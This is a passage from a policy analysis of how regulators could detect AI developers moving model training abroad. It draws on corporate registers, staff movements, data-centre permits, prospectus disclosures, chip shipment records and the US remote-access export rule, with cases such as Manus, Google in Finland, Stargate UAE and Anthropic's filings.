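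The order reversed the sale but not Manus's move to Singapore. Gordon notes that by late April Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and investors had received their money. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports that Manus told its users on 11 August, 106 days after the order, that it was separating from Meta. By early September the founders were back in control, but China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) still described the company as based in Singapore. A government that can order a buyer to return shares has no comparable remedy once a developer has finished a model abroad and copied the weights.

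Moving a single training run offshore would also be much harder to notice than Manus's move. Manus made news because it dismissed staff and withdrew from the Chinese market, and a developer moving one run would have no reason to do either.

### MiroMind

MiroMind is a closer match for a model developer, since its stated purpose is fundamental AI research. It belongs to Shanda Group, the investment company of Chen Tianqiao, who made his fortune in Chinese online games. On 18 January 2026, ten days after the Manus review began, MiroMind's *Realignment of Operational Focus and International Compliance Standards* (2026) announced that the company would do its research exclusively in Singapore, while other Shanda subsidiaries developed applications for local markets. The company asked some Shanghai staff to relocate, according to tech360.tv's *Shanda Group's MiroMind Shifts AI Research to Singapore*,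 a summary of a South China Morning Post story.

This time officials acted without waiting for a sale. In March they cautioned Chen's team against moving technology out of China unilaterally, he told Bloomberg in an interview carried in The Straits Times' *Chinese billionaire overhauls AI start-up*. That was six to ten weeks after the public statement, compared with six months for Manus. Chen said he settled the matter by promising that the Chinese and foreign businesses would not share code or information, and would move as few people and as little data between them as possible.

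The warning may still have come too late to keep the team in China. SBS's *중국 떠나라" 통보하자…중국 정부 '전방위 압박'*, a Korean broadcaster's summary of a Washington Post report, says that MiroMind told employees in January to leave China and had none left there by the time of the report. MiroMind's January statement presented the end of prominent scientist Dai Jifeng's advisory role as part of the reorganisation, but he told the Post that he left because the company tried to force him to move abroad. Chen denies this. Such disputes are useful to a regulator because someone will usually refuse when a company asks a whole team to emigrate.

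### Travel limits on AI staff

China has also begun to control staff movements in advance. Some AI engineers at private companies already had to report foreign trips to the authorities. *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent*, a Bloomberg story carried by ThePrint in May 2026, reported that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba now needed approval before travelling abroad. Officials choose these people by their importance to the country rather than only by rank or employer. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes this as an extension of controls that began with DeepSeek. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and neither company nor the industry ministry answered Bloomberg's questions.

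InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) summarises a late September Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies now also need approval to travel abroad, even for short trips. This extension could be more informative to a regulator than the original rule, because an engineer's trip abroad may be for a conference, but an application that covers the whole family outside the school holidays looks more like emigration.

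A separate regulation, State Council Order No. 841, lets authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country over violations of export-control or technology-transfer rules. Mondaq's *China Links Export Controls To Exit Bans* warns that the person may get no notice and that the government has not explained how long a ban can last.

Requiring approval for travel nearly eliminates two of the delays that reduce usable warning. The regulator learns about the trip from the traveller's own application, and it does not need to draft an order, because the traveller can't lawfully leave until it agrees. If the four engineers who flew to Malaysia with their hard drives had been on the list of people who need approval, they would have had to ask first. But there is no public count of how many people are on the list, and junior engineers may well not be.

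The requirement doesn't stop an engineer in Beijing from operating a rented cluster remotely. It also gives companies a reason to hire abroad. One person who does business with Chinese companies told Fortune (2026) that some of their researchers can't leave without telling the government, so the companies need a Singapore office with local employees. Most democracies could not require private engineers to get permission to travel, so their regulators would have to rely on the records that a company leaves when it sets up abroad and staffs an office.

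### What company registers show

Singapore's Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA) keeps the country's company register, a public list of legal entities. The free listing for Manus's Singapore company gives its name, number, registration date, legal form, address, status and line of business, which is "development of software and applications (except games and cybersecurity)". It doesn't mention AI, training or China. The official paid report arrives in about 30 minutes and adds the directors and shareholders.

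Companies House, the British equivalent, is free to search. It lists each company's directors and, in most cases, anyone who owns more than 25% of it. This helps less when the owner is a holding company in a place like the Cayman Islands, which does not publish shareholders.

Both countries usually register a simple online application within a day or so, and the official entry appears soon afterwards. Free copies of the register can take longer to update. ACRA Watch's *BUTTERFLY GDNS DEVELOPMENT PTE. LTD*, a listing for an unrelated company, relied on data that the site had imported 24 days earlier. But most of the detection delay comes from working out whose company it is. A regulator can search for a name it knows, and Butterfly Effect used the same name in both countries, but the Kuala Lumpur company had no such recognizable name.

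Trademark records can connect a foreign company to a developer's product. Manus's Singapore company applied to register the product's name in the United States on 31 March 2025, according to Gleanmark's *MANUS Trademark*, and the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2025/025* (2025) named the same company in June. Thus, 99 days before the press reported the move, a public record showed that the Singapore company was claiming the brand. This was probably the earliest informative sign in the case, although many companies hold foreign trademarks through a foreign affiliate. A developer that moved only a training run would have no new product name to register.

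US securities filings can also connect a subsidiary with its parent, but much more slowly. Publicly traded companies, unlike private ones, attach a list of their subsidiaries to their annual report, with the country or state of each. Large companies must file within 60 days of the end of their financial year, so a subsidiary created in January could first appear about 14 months later. Companies may also leave out subsidiaries that would be insignificant even if added together, which might include a new company whose only purpose is to sign a lease. The list is useful for identifying the owner of a company that a regulator has already noticed.

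A new company is weak evidence even when the regulator knows who owns it. Registration in Singapore costs a few hundred dollars, and service firms supply the resident director that the law requires. Any business that wants to hire locally, open a bank account or sign contracts with local customers may need a local company. Fortune describes Singapore as the usual first step abroad for companies of Chinese origin. A developer can also incorporate abroad without moving anything. Moonshot, for example, was working in Beijing the whole time its legal home was abroad. The Next Web reports that it was among several Chinese start-ups that considered moving their legal home back to mainland China after the Manus decision.

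### What staff moves leave behind

Job advertisements are the easiest evidence of a staff move to collect. By the time TMTPost reported Manus's layoffs, the company was advertising in Singapore for AI engineers, data scientists and development managers at 8,000 to 16,000 Singapore dollars a month. KrASIA found it was also hiring in San Mateo and Tokyo. However, the first reports of these advertisements came only after the core engineers had moved. A company that relocates its existing staff may advertise late or not at all.

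Visa rules can force some disclosure. Singapore generally requires an employer to advertise a job for 14 days before it applies for an Employment Pass, the main permit for skilled foreigners, but it exempts transfers within a company, which are the moves a regulator would most want to see. In the United Kingdom, a company needs a licence to sponsor foreign workers, and the government publishes the names of licence holders. A decision on a licence usually takes less than eight weeks. A new subsidiary on that list probably intends to bring people in, though the list does not show how many or for what work. Applications for individual workers stay confidential, so the home regulator would need the host country's help to see them.

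Office leases are less useful because many are private contracts, and in England only those longer than seven years have to be entered on the land register. The address in a company register may be a serviced office or belong to the firm that handled the registration. Profiles on sites such as LinkedIn can show that several engineers moved to a different city in the same month, but people update them late, if at all, and a careful employer can ask staff to wait.

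If a developer closed a large team in the United States, that would also show up in layoff notices. Federal law requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and many states publish the notices. This would help identify a company that was leaving, but not one that was sending a single training run abroad.

The job titles matter more than the number of jobs. A large training run needs cluster operations staff, who watch thousands of chips, deal with failed servers and restart the computation after a fault. It also needs training infrastructure engineers, who write the software that divides the work among the chips and regularly saves its progress. A sales office needs account managers, lawyers and engineers who help customers, but not cluster operations staff or training infrastructure engineers. Advertisements for "AI engineers", like Manus's, could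 be for either a training operation or a sales office. An advertisement that asks for experience running jobs on thousands of chips is much stronger evidence of planned training, especially in a city where the developer has only had a sales team.

A developer that ships its own chips abroad needs technicians at the site, but one that rents chips may hire nobody there, and the only relevant job advertisements may be the provider's. The absence of foreign hiring for technicians therefore tells a regulator very little about whether the developer is renting chips.

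### Lead times

A reasonable estimate is that a new foreign company will be registered between a few days and about five months before training starts. The low end reflects how quickly registers accept applications, and the high end is based on the earliest plausible registration date for the Kuala Lumpur company. The range excludes the 23 months between the registration of Manus's Singapore company and the reported move, because there is no sign that the founders were planning to leave in 2023. Incorporation gives no warning if the developer already has a company in the host country, and most large developers already have one in at least one foreign country.

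Staff transfers give between a few days and about four months of warning. A small team can fly out shortly before a run, as in Malaysia. Moving a whole technical team takes longer. Manus had its core engineers in Singapore within 10 to 14 weeks of its April funding round, and a new British subsidiary might need two months to get a sponsor licence before it could apply for the first visa. No public case connects a staff transfer to the start date of a large training run, so the four-month figure assumes that the cluster is ready when the team arrives. The warning is longer if the chips arrive after the team does.

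A developer can take both steps within the same few weeks, so a regulator should not add these two ranges together. Manus's engineers had already left by the time the press reported their transfer, so a regulator relying on the press would have had none of those four months.

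## Public filings, compute contracts and building permits

A developer can move training offshore without relocating its staff, but someone still has to sign a contract for the chips. If the chips need a new building, someone also has to buy land, apply for permits and order electricity. These steps create records, some of which appear years before training could start and others after it has begun.

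### Google's land and permits in Finland

Google (2026) announced on 9 September that it would invest at least €13 billion in Finland during 2027 and 2028, at Hamina, Kajaani, Muhos and Vaala. It called this its largest single investment in Europe and gave no opening date for the new data centres.

The first public record of two of the sites dates from 650 days earlier. On 28 November 2024, the Finnish government allowed Metsähallitus, the company that manages state forests, to sell Google about 1,400 hectares in Kajaani and Muhos for €27 million. The prime minister called the sale "historic" in scale, according to Good News Finland's *Two potentially major investments move forward in Finland*. The sale committed Google to very little. The price was about 0.2% of the later investment, and Forbes.ua's *Google приобретет 1400 га земли в Финляндии для строительства дата-центров* reported that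 the company would decide what to do with the land only after land-use planning.

The planning documents were more specific, but the applicant was Tuike Finland Oy, a Google subsidiary whose name doesn't mention Google. Tuike completed the programme for its environmental assessment at Kajaani on 25 June 2025, 441 days before Google's announcement, according to the version history in its *Kajaani-Otanmäki palvelinkeskushankkeen YVA-ohjelma* (2025). An analyst could have worked out the link to Google from the address in Kainuun ELY-keskus' *Yhteysviranomaisen lausunto ympäristövaikutusten arviointiohjelmasta* (2025), the regional authority's opinion on the programme. The address is in Hamina, where Google bought a paper mill in 2009 and later converted it into a data centre. An analyst who also remembered the land sale would have had little doubt that Google was behind the project.

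Tuike started the environmental impact assessment for its Muhos project on 16 September 2025, according to the authority's opinion on Ymparisto.fi, the Finnish environmental administration's website. *Lausuntopyyntö Tuike Finland Oy:n Muhoksen palvelinkeskushankkeen YVA-ohjelmasta* (2025), a comment from the Natural Resources Institute Finland (Luke), describes a plan for nine data-centre buildings on about 571 hectares. The regional authority put the assessment programme online for 30 days, left a paper copy in the Muhos library and invited the public to a meeting with a video link, which a foreign regulator could have attended remotely (Pohjois-Pohjanmaan ELY-keskus, 2025).

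Public documents on the Kajaani data centre would have revealed a lot about the project's size but almost nothing about its purpose. The environmental impact assessment was compulsory because the combined fuel capacity of the planned backup generators exceeded a legal threshold, according to Kainuun liitto's *Lausunto Kajaani-Otanmäki palvelinkeskuksen ympäristövaikutusten arviointiohjelmasta*, a comment from the regional council. Backup generators are a fair guide to how much electricity a site will use, but a site needs them whether its servers train models or answer search queries. Google's announcement mentions its AI model, Gemini, alongside Search, Maps and YouTube.

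Work can begin before the assessment ends, as it did at Tuike's two sites. By early October 2026 the company had cleared 330 hectares of forest at Muhos and nearly 200 at Kajaani, according to UNN's *Google was ordered to halt the construction of data centers in Finland*, which relays a Guardian story. Finland's Licensing and Supervision Agency then told the company to stop felling trees, moving earth and building roads by 23 October. Surveys and planning could continue, and the final assessment reports were due later in the year, according to Qazinform's *Finland orders Google unit to halt work at 2 planned data centers*. Google replied that it had acted in good faith under forestry law and would follow the agency's recommendations.

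A regulator that waits for a final permit may lose months, because a developer in a hurry can clear the site before the permit is issued. Clearings of this size also show up well in satellite images. The American political reaction came later still. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* reports that President Trump singled out the Finnish plan only after Google's announcement, while threatening a tax on companies that build abroad.

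### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE, near Abu Dhabi, is the best-documented foreign site with a US frontier developer among its partners. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the one-gigawatt cluster with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus that the US and UAE governments unveiled in May 2025, during a visit by President Trump.

Outsiders can follow Stargate's construction mainly through companies with a stake in it. In October 2025, G42 gave 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts. In February 2026, the construction company ALEC told the Dubai stock exchange that the building structures were up and that mechanical and electrical work was well under way, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. ALEC disclosed this in a statement to its shareholders, and a contractor without listed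 shares might have published nothing.

In May, the UAE's ambassador to Washington said that the first chips had arrived and that the campus's first 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", according to the Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). An executive at Khazna, the data-centre company working on the campus, was less optimistic in August. He said that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed within about 12 months of the announcement, and that Khazna would hand over capacity to customers before the end of 2026, according to the Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). It was still unclear on 27 October how far the first phase had progressed, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

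Even the first phase is large enough for a frontier run. An H100 at full power needs about 1.7 kilowatts, including Epoch AI's allowances for networking and cooling, so 200 megawatts could supply around 117,000 of them. The 54,000 chips that could complete a run like Grok 4's in nine months need about 92 megawatts, slightly less than the power capacity of one of the two buildings. Newer chips need less power for the same computation, so a regulator searching foreign planning records for possible frontier training sites should probably start well below 90 megawatts.

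Future construction in the UAE may be harder to follow. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres there in March 2026, and an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target the next month. In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was reworking the five-gigawatt plan into a network of smaller sites, some underground. Smaller sites attract less attention, but The National points out that each needs its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling, which means more suppliers and more paperwork.

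### What companies have to disclose, and when

A company with shares listed in the United States has four business days to report a material agreement on Form 8-K. But the rule mainly covers agreements outside the ordinary course of business, and renting computing power is ordinary business for a cloud provider or an AI developer. Whether an agreement is material also depends on the size of the company. Renting 2,400 H100s for nine months would cost about $31 million, which Google could spend without telling its shareholders. Many foreign companies listed in the United States instead file Form 6-K, which has no fixed four-day deadline. A provider in the host country might well be one of them.

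A private company doesn't have to file either form. In the United States, it generally doesn't have to publish its accounts, contracts or suppliers' names. This changes when it prepares to sell shares to the public, because it has to file a prospectus. It can submit a draft to the regulator confidentially first, but it must publish the drafts and the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts formal presentations to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. The public version followed on 26 October, 147 days later, which is about as long as a training run the size of Grok 4's would take on 100,000 H100s.

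Suppliers' filings can expose a private developer's plans sooner. In May 2026, SpaceX's prospectus revealed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI built. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites CNBC's reading of the prospectus. Nscale's prospectus lists Microsoft and Anthropic among its expected major customers, as The Korea Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale, Anthropic in talks for new $45 bil. AI cloud deal* (2026) reports. The same filing process revealed ByteDance's Norwegian lease. SpaceX and Nscale disclosed this information because they were raising money and investors want to know who the paying customers will be, not to help anyone monitor AI training.

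Lenders often want to know where the hardware will be. Apollo and Blackstone have been arranging about $36 billion of debt for a company that will buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page for investors, lists the reported locations as several US states, including New York, Texas and Louisiana. A regulator with access to the loan documents could check the locations, but such documents are normally confidential.

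Electricity companies may learn of a planned data centre before almost anyone else. Google chose its northern Finnish locations with the help of Fingrid, the national grid operator, and Business Finland, a government agency. Both must have known of the plans before the public did, though neither had a duty to tell a foreign government. Power projects are sometimes publicly documented too. Two Emirati utilities have financed a $980 million, one-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centres, and a 94-megawatt battery near Google's Kajaani site is due to start operating in late 2027. Such projects may indicate when large loads will arrive, but not whose computations will cause them.

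### What Anthropic's prospectus reveals about building abroad

Anthropic told investors that most of its data centres are in the United States, which exposes it to changes in regulation, moratoriums on construction and power failures. It also said that opposition to data centres had become more organised, and that its prominence could draw attention to projects linked to it. To limit these risks, it was expanding its international network and reducing its dependence on the United States, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*, a Portuguese-language summary of a Dow Jones report.

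The prospectus is unusually good evidence of motive because a frontier developer gives possible domestic restrictions as a reason to build abroad, and a company can be sued for misleading statements in a prospectus. But those restrictions apply to buildings and electricity, and a company could want to avoid them without objecting to any rule about how it trains models. Companies also include risk warnings partly as a legal formality. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, who read the whole document closely, describes such filings as mostly repetitious boilerplate.

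Anthropic's contracts suggest a modest shift abroad so far. In August 2026 it signed a six-year, $10 billion deal for computing power in Norway with Volta Infra, a start-up founded that January, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power*. On 16 October an executive disclosed a lease at Point Tupper in Nova Scotia, the company's first in Canada, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs lease for first Canadian data center*. The Norwegian deal is less than 2% of Anthropic's commitments for future computing capacity and infrastructure, which its prospectus puts at $542 billion to $567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, a summary of a Fortune story. A new partnership to build sites for Anthropic has "an initial focus on the United States", according to Macquarie, whose funds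 will co-own the sites. The foreign share could be larger than these deals suggest, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft might supply some of their capacity from other countries.

The published totals vary widely. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that one aggregate figure is blacked out in the public version of the filing, and MarketWatch reached as much as $807 billion by adding contracts with different terms, some of them optional. How little was public before the prospectus matters more to a regulator. Shortly before it appeared, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* counted more than $180 billion of commitments in the company's own announcements, roughly a third of the lower total.

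According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic manages its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides it, though that split would be the most useful figure for predicting a training run. Tom's Hardware estimates from the accounts that at least 66% of spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27% to serving paying customers. If a new foreign site were typical of the whole company, most of its work would be research or training of some kind, but it may not be typical, because serving foreign customers is one of the main reasons to have a foreign site. Anthropic could also change what the site does without signing a new contract if its software for distributing work among different suppliers' chips covers the site.

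Anthropic's newest leases may also make building records less informative. Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, partners provide the property, power and day-to-day operation, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. The five-year lease payments come to $125.2 billion before interest. If partners use this model abroad, the planning application and grid contract will probably be in the landlord's name. That would make Anthropic harder to identify than Google was in Finland, where its subsidiary's address revealed the connection.

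### Public threats to leave

Companies sometimes announce that a rule may drive them out. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act, but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and in September the company announced an office in Dublin. Had he carried out the threat, OpenAI would have withdrawn a product from Europe without moving any training runs.

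Google's warning to Finland is a better test, because planning records show what the company was doing at the time. In April 2025 the Finnish government proposed raising the electricity tax on data centres. A Google spokesman told the broadcaster Yle that the company was reassessing which countries to build in, and that the tax was a political risk for its plans at Hamina, Kajaani and Muhos, according to the Verkkouutiset article *Yle*. Google's consultants finished the first draft of the Kajaani assessment programme on 30 May and completed the programme less than a month later. Google may have been genuinely undecided, since a study costs little compared with a data centre, but it kept preparing to build.

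A company can easily threaten to move training offshore, and the threat is most useful to it while the rule is still a proposal. A developer that had already decided to move a training run would have good reason to keep quiet. Public threats are therefore weak evidence of preparation, though they help a regulator decide which company's filings to read next.

An announcement made just after a political event can similarly mislead by looking like a reaction to it. Sunnucks reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a $15 billion data-centre push in Malaysia the day after the US midterm elections. The plan almost certainly predated the vote, since Google had permission to buy land in Finland 21 months before it announced its investment there.

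### How long from the first record to the first use

The table compares four new developments with two leases of existing data centres. Two of the six sites are in the United States and are included because Anthropic's contracts there have clearer dates than its foreign ones. Together AI, an American company that rents out computing power, and HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company, announced their 250-megawatt project too recently to measure an interval. A dash marks a missing date.

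| Site | Land and permit records | Deal became public | First power or use | From deal to first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | — | May 2025 | due by the end of 2026 | about 19 months |
| Google, Kajaani and Muhos | land sale cleared November 2024; assessments unfinished in October 2026 | September 2026 | no opening date; construction in 2027 and 2028 | about 28 months, if the sites open at the end of 2028 |
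| Together AI and HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia, 250 MW | — | August 2026 | — | — |
| Anthropic at Monarch, West Virginia, 460 MW | campus plan public in January 2026 | August 2026 | due at the end of 2027 | about 16 months |
| Anthropic at Colossus 1, Tennessee | already built | May 2026 | about May or June 2026 | a few weeks at most |
| ByteDance in Malaysia, H100 lease | already built | March 2026 | February 2025 | minus 13 months |

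New sites often open later than planned. Microsoft dropped out of another Nscale project after problems with the power connection pushed the expected supply date into the 2030s, according to The Korea Times. Delays give a regulator more time, so it can treat the planned opening date as the earliest plausible one. Land records can also give earlier notice, as in the Monarch deal. ITPro's *Reports* dates the campus plan to January 2026, which makes the notice 23 months instead of 16. For Google's Finnish sites, counting from the land sale gives about 49 months instead of 28.

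The start date of the Colossus lease is inferred from its price. IBTimes Australia puts the original deal at roughly $45 billion, which is 36 monthly payments of $1.25 billion. Counting back 36 months from May 2029 puts the first payment around May or June 2026, and the deal became public in May.

A contract for computing capacity that has not been built yet gives an estimated 12 to 19 months of warning. The upper end comes from Stargate UAE, and the lower end from Anthropic's prospectus, which mentions buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If the developer has to start with bare land, the site can give two to four years of warning. If the capacity is already running, public records may give a few weeks of warning or none.

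Rented capacity can also be large. ITPro puts Anthropic's SpaceX deal at up to 300 megawatts, enough for about 176,000 H100s and more than three times what a run like Grok 4's would need. Few providers have that much to spare, and this one was in the United States. But the deal's 90-day termination clause means that a cluster of this size can change tenants within three months. If a foreign provider offered one on similar terms, a developer could rent enough capacity for a frontier run without any construction that outsiders could notice.

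New construction gives regulators long notice only once per site. While Stargate UAE is being built, a regulator has more than a year to ask what it is for, but it would get no such notice if a tenant later switched the data halls from inference to training.

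## Chip shipments and export licences

Training can't start in a finished data hall until the chips arrive. Each delivery leaves records with several companies and usually with two governments, and for some destinations the US government has to approve it first. These records give early warning only if at least one of them reaches a regulator before the chips reach the hall.

### From the order to the data hall

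An order for AI chips usually passes through several companies. Nvidia designs the chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. A server maker builds them into servers or racks, then sells those to a cloud provider or data-centre operator. The buyer may rent them to a developer whose name isn't in the sales records.

| Step | Who records it | What the record contains | When an authority gets it |
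|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Chip maker and server maker | Buyer, model, quantity | Only if it asks |
| Licence application, where the law requires one | BIS | Parties, quantity, intended use | Before shipment |
| Departure from the United States | Exporter, in a government filing system | Recipient, value, product code, any licence number | Two hours before take-off, or 24 hours before loading onto a ship |
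| Arrival | Host country's customs | Importer, value, product code | On arrival |
| Installation | Operator | Serial numbers, location | Only if it asks or inspects |
| Monthly trade statistics | Statistics agencies | Totals by product and country | About three to five weeks after the month ends |

Two hours gives US customs enough time to stop a shipment that lacks a licence, but far too little to find out what a lawful shipment is for. Many shipments involve no US filing. If a server maker in Taiwan sends racks straight to Malaysia, US export law still covers them as a "re-export", but they don't pass through a US port or US customs.

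Outsiders see even less, because US law keeps individual export filings confidential. Ship manifests for cargo entering the United States are partly public, but aircraft manifests are not, and expensive servers usually travel by air. Trade statistics combine all buyers' purchases, and the standard international product codes don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones.

Trade statistics are also published late. Malaysia's October 2026 figures were public by 20 November, when EconoTimes' *Malaysia Sets Record RM41.8 Billion Trade Surplus Amid U.S. Chip Risks* (2026) reported them, so a delivery on 1 October would have taken about 50 days to appear, and one on 31 October about 20. That is fairly quick, as the United States typically takes about five weeks after the end of the month. These figures can't identify one developer's cluster, but they can reveal a regional trend, such as the rise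 of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of American AI chips, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links to tighter US controls on China.

Chip makers' sales figures can mislead because the country that receives the invoice may not receive the chips. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 figures but used only 1% of the chips, according to *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, an account by the news aggregator Head Topics of remarks by Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong. Wong said most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never entered the country.

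### The remote access rule

For years, US export controls covered chips but not the computing power they supplied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), changes that. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters, or a parent with headquarters, in Macau, China or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes.

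BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. National Law Review calculates that five of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with 72 chips each, would also exceed it. If the chips in the Malaysian hard-drive case were H100s, the cluster would have had about 38 million TPP, more than three times the threshold.

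The limit applies to the total across "linked data centres", sites that share work over a network as a single system. Otherwise, a provider could put 700 H100s in each of ten buildings and stay below the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. A developer could still combine small rentals from several unrelated providers, as Moonshot reportedly did.

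The rule requires a chip seller to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre refuses to provide it, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a data centre with a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company. Chip suppliers will therefore have to collect information about data centre customers that ordinary shipping records leave out.

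The obligations continue after delivery. An operator that starts providing more than the permitted amount of computing to a covered company needs BIS's approval, even if it had no part in importing the chips. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products or videos, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The rule also applies to data centres that US companies run, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

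Data centres that were already serving covered companies above the threshold need an approved licence, not just an application, by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. Those that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions", so the main threat is that BIS will refuse them more chips, since it cannot turn off the ones they already have.

The rule's controls on rented computing may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit power over such rentals. Congress has not passed the bill. If a court found that BIS had exceeded its powers, it might strike down these controls and leave the licences for physical shipments in place.

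BIS now uses "super intelligence" or "SI" under Executive Order 14434 to mean much the same thing as "AI", so a search for these documents needs to include all three terms.

These limits on rented computing don't apply to a US developer that rents chips abroad for its own use. The rule's provisions on five countries matter more for American companies.

### US companies report instead of applying

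Advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to divert them. But the requirement doesn't apply if the recipient or end user, or its parent company, has its headquarters in the United States and someone reports the shipment to BIS. If a US developer sends chips to one of these countries for a relocated training run, BIS may get a report instead of a licence application.

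The company that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips has to file the report. This will usually be a supplier, though a developer that ships its own chips would have to report itself. Under the new section 743.10, as National Law Review (2026) summarises it, the report must identify:

- the companies involved and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product, its export classification and its TPP
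- the quantity and the date of the transaction

It is due by the first business day of the following month, so it is a good record of where chips went, but BIS can receive it after the chips arrive. It also doesn't have to include whether the owner will use the chips for training or inference.

Suppose a supplier ships racks to a US company's data hall in Malaysia on 1 December 2026, and they arrive four days later. Nvidia has said that xAI began training at Colossus 19 days after the first rack reached the floor. At that speed, the Malaysian run would start on 24 December. The report to BIS isn't due until 4 January, the first business day of the new year. The lead time is 23 days and the detection delay is at least 34, so training would start 11 days before the reporting deadline. If the same racks left on 30 December, BIS would have the report 18 days before training began, and would need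 to understand it and issue an order within that time.

Few developers can match xAI's speed, and a frontier cluster won't arrive in one delivery. The 54,000 H100s needed for a run like Grok 4's have a combined TPP of about 855 million, equal to about 330 GB200 racks. Reports on the first racks would probably reach BIS while the supplier was still delivering the last. Small clusters would give BIS less warning. About 15 racks, the equivalent of 2,400 H100s, would fit on one cargo plane and could be enough for a brief final stage of training.

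BIS might get earlier notice if the developer rented new chips from a Malaysian operator, because the recipient would be the operator, which would not be headquartered in the US. But the exclusion also covers American end users, and it is unclear whether a company that only rents computing power counts as one. If it does, the supplier can report after shipment; otherwise, someone has to apply for a licence before shipment.

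BIS would get neither a licence application nor a monthly report for shipments to much of the world. Norway, Finland and Canada, where Google and Anthropic have been expanding, are not among the five countries or the groups of countries for which US law already required licences. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list, but the reporting requirement would cover only shipments made after that.

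The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long required similar post-shipment reports for high-performance computers sent to certain destinations. The new reports would be much more useful as a warning if they were due earlier. If suppliers had to report exempt shipments 30 days before departure, BIS would have had 53 days' notice before training began in the December example.

### What Malaysia and Singapore know

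In July 2025, Malaysia introduced a permit rule that requires anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from the country, or transshipping them through it, to notify the authorities at least 30 days beforehand. These notices could reveal that a developer is moving a cluster from Malaysia to a third country.

Malaysia's government has been slower to record chip imports. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On 1 December he told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reported that he had asked Washington for a list of the buyers so that customs could tell whether anyone later moved the equipment.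 CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) adds that the lack of proper records was making the new US restrictions difficult to enforce.

The first monthly reports to BIS were also due on 1 December. Those reports and its licence files should eventually give BIS much of the list Johari wanted, at least for new shipments. They won't cover the chips that reached Malaysia before November 2026, which include those easiest to rent.

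More than a year earlier, US senator Tom Cotton (2025) had urged the Commerce Department to help Malaysia screen the owners of its many new data-centre companies. He also suggested using software on the chips to prevent diversion, and pointed to a White House plan to explore chips that can verify their own location. A reliable location check would reveal that a cluster had been moved after installation, even if nobody filed any paperwork.

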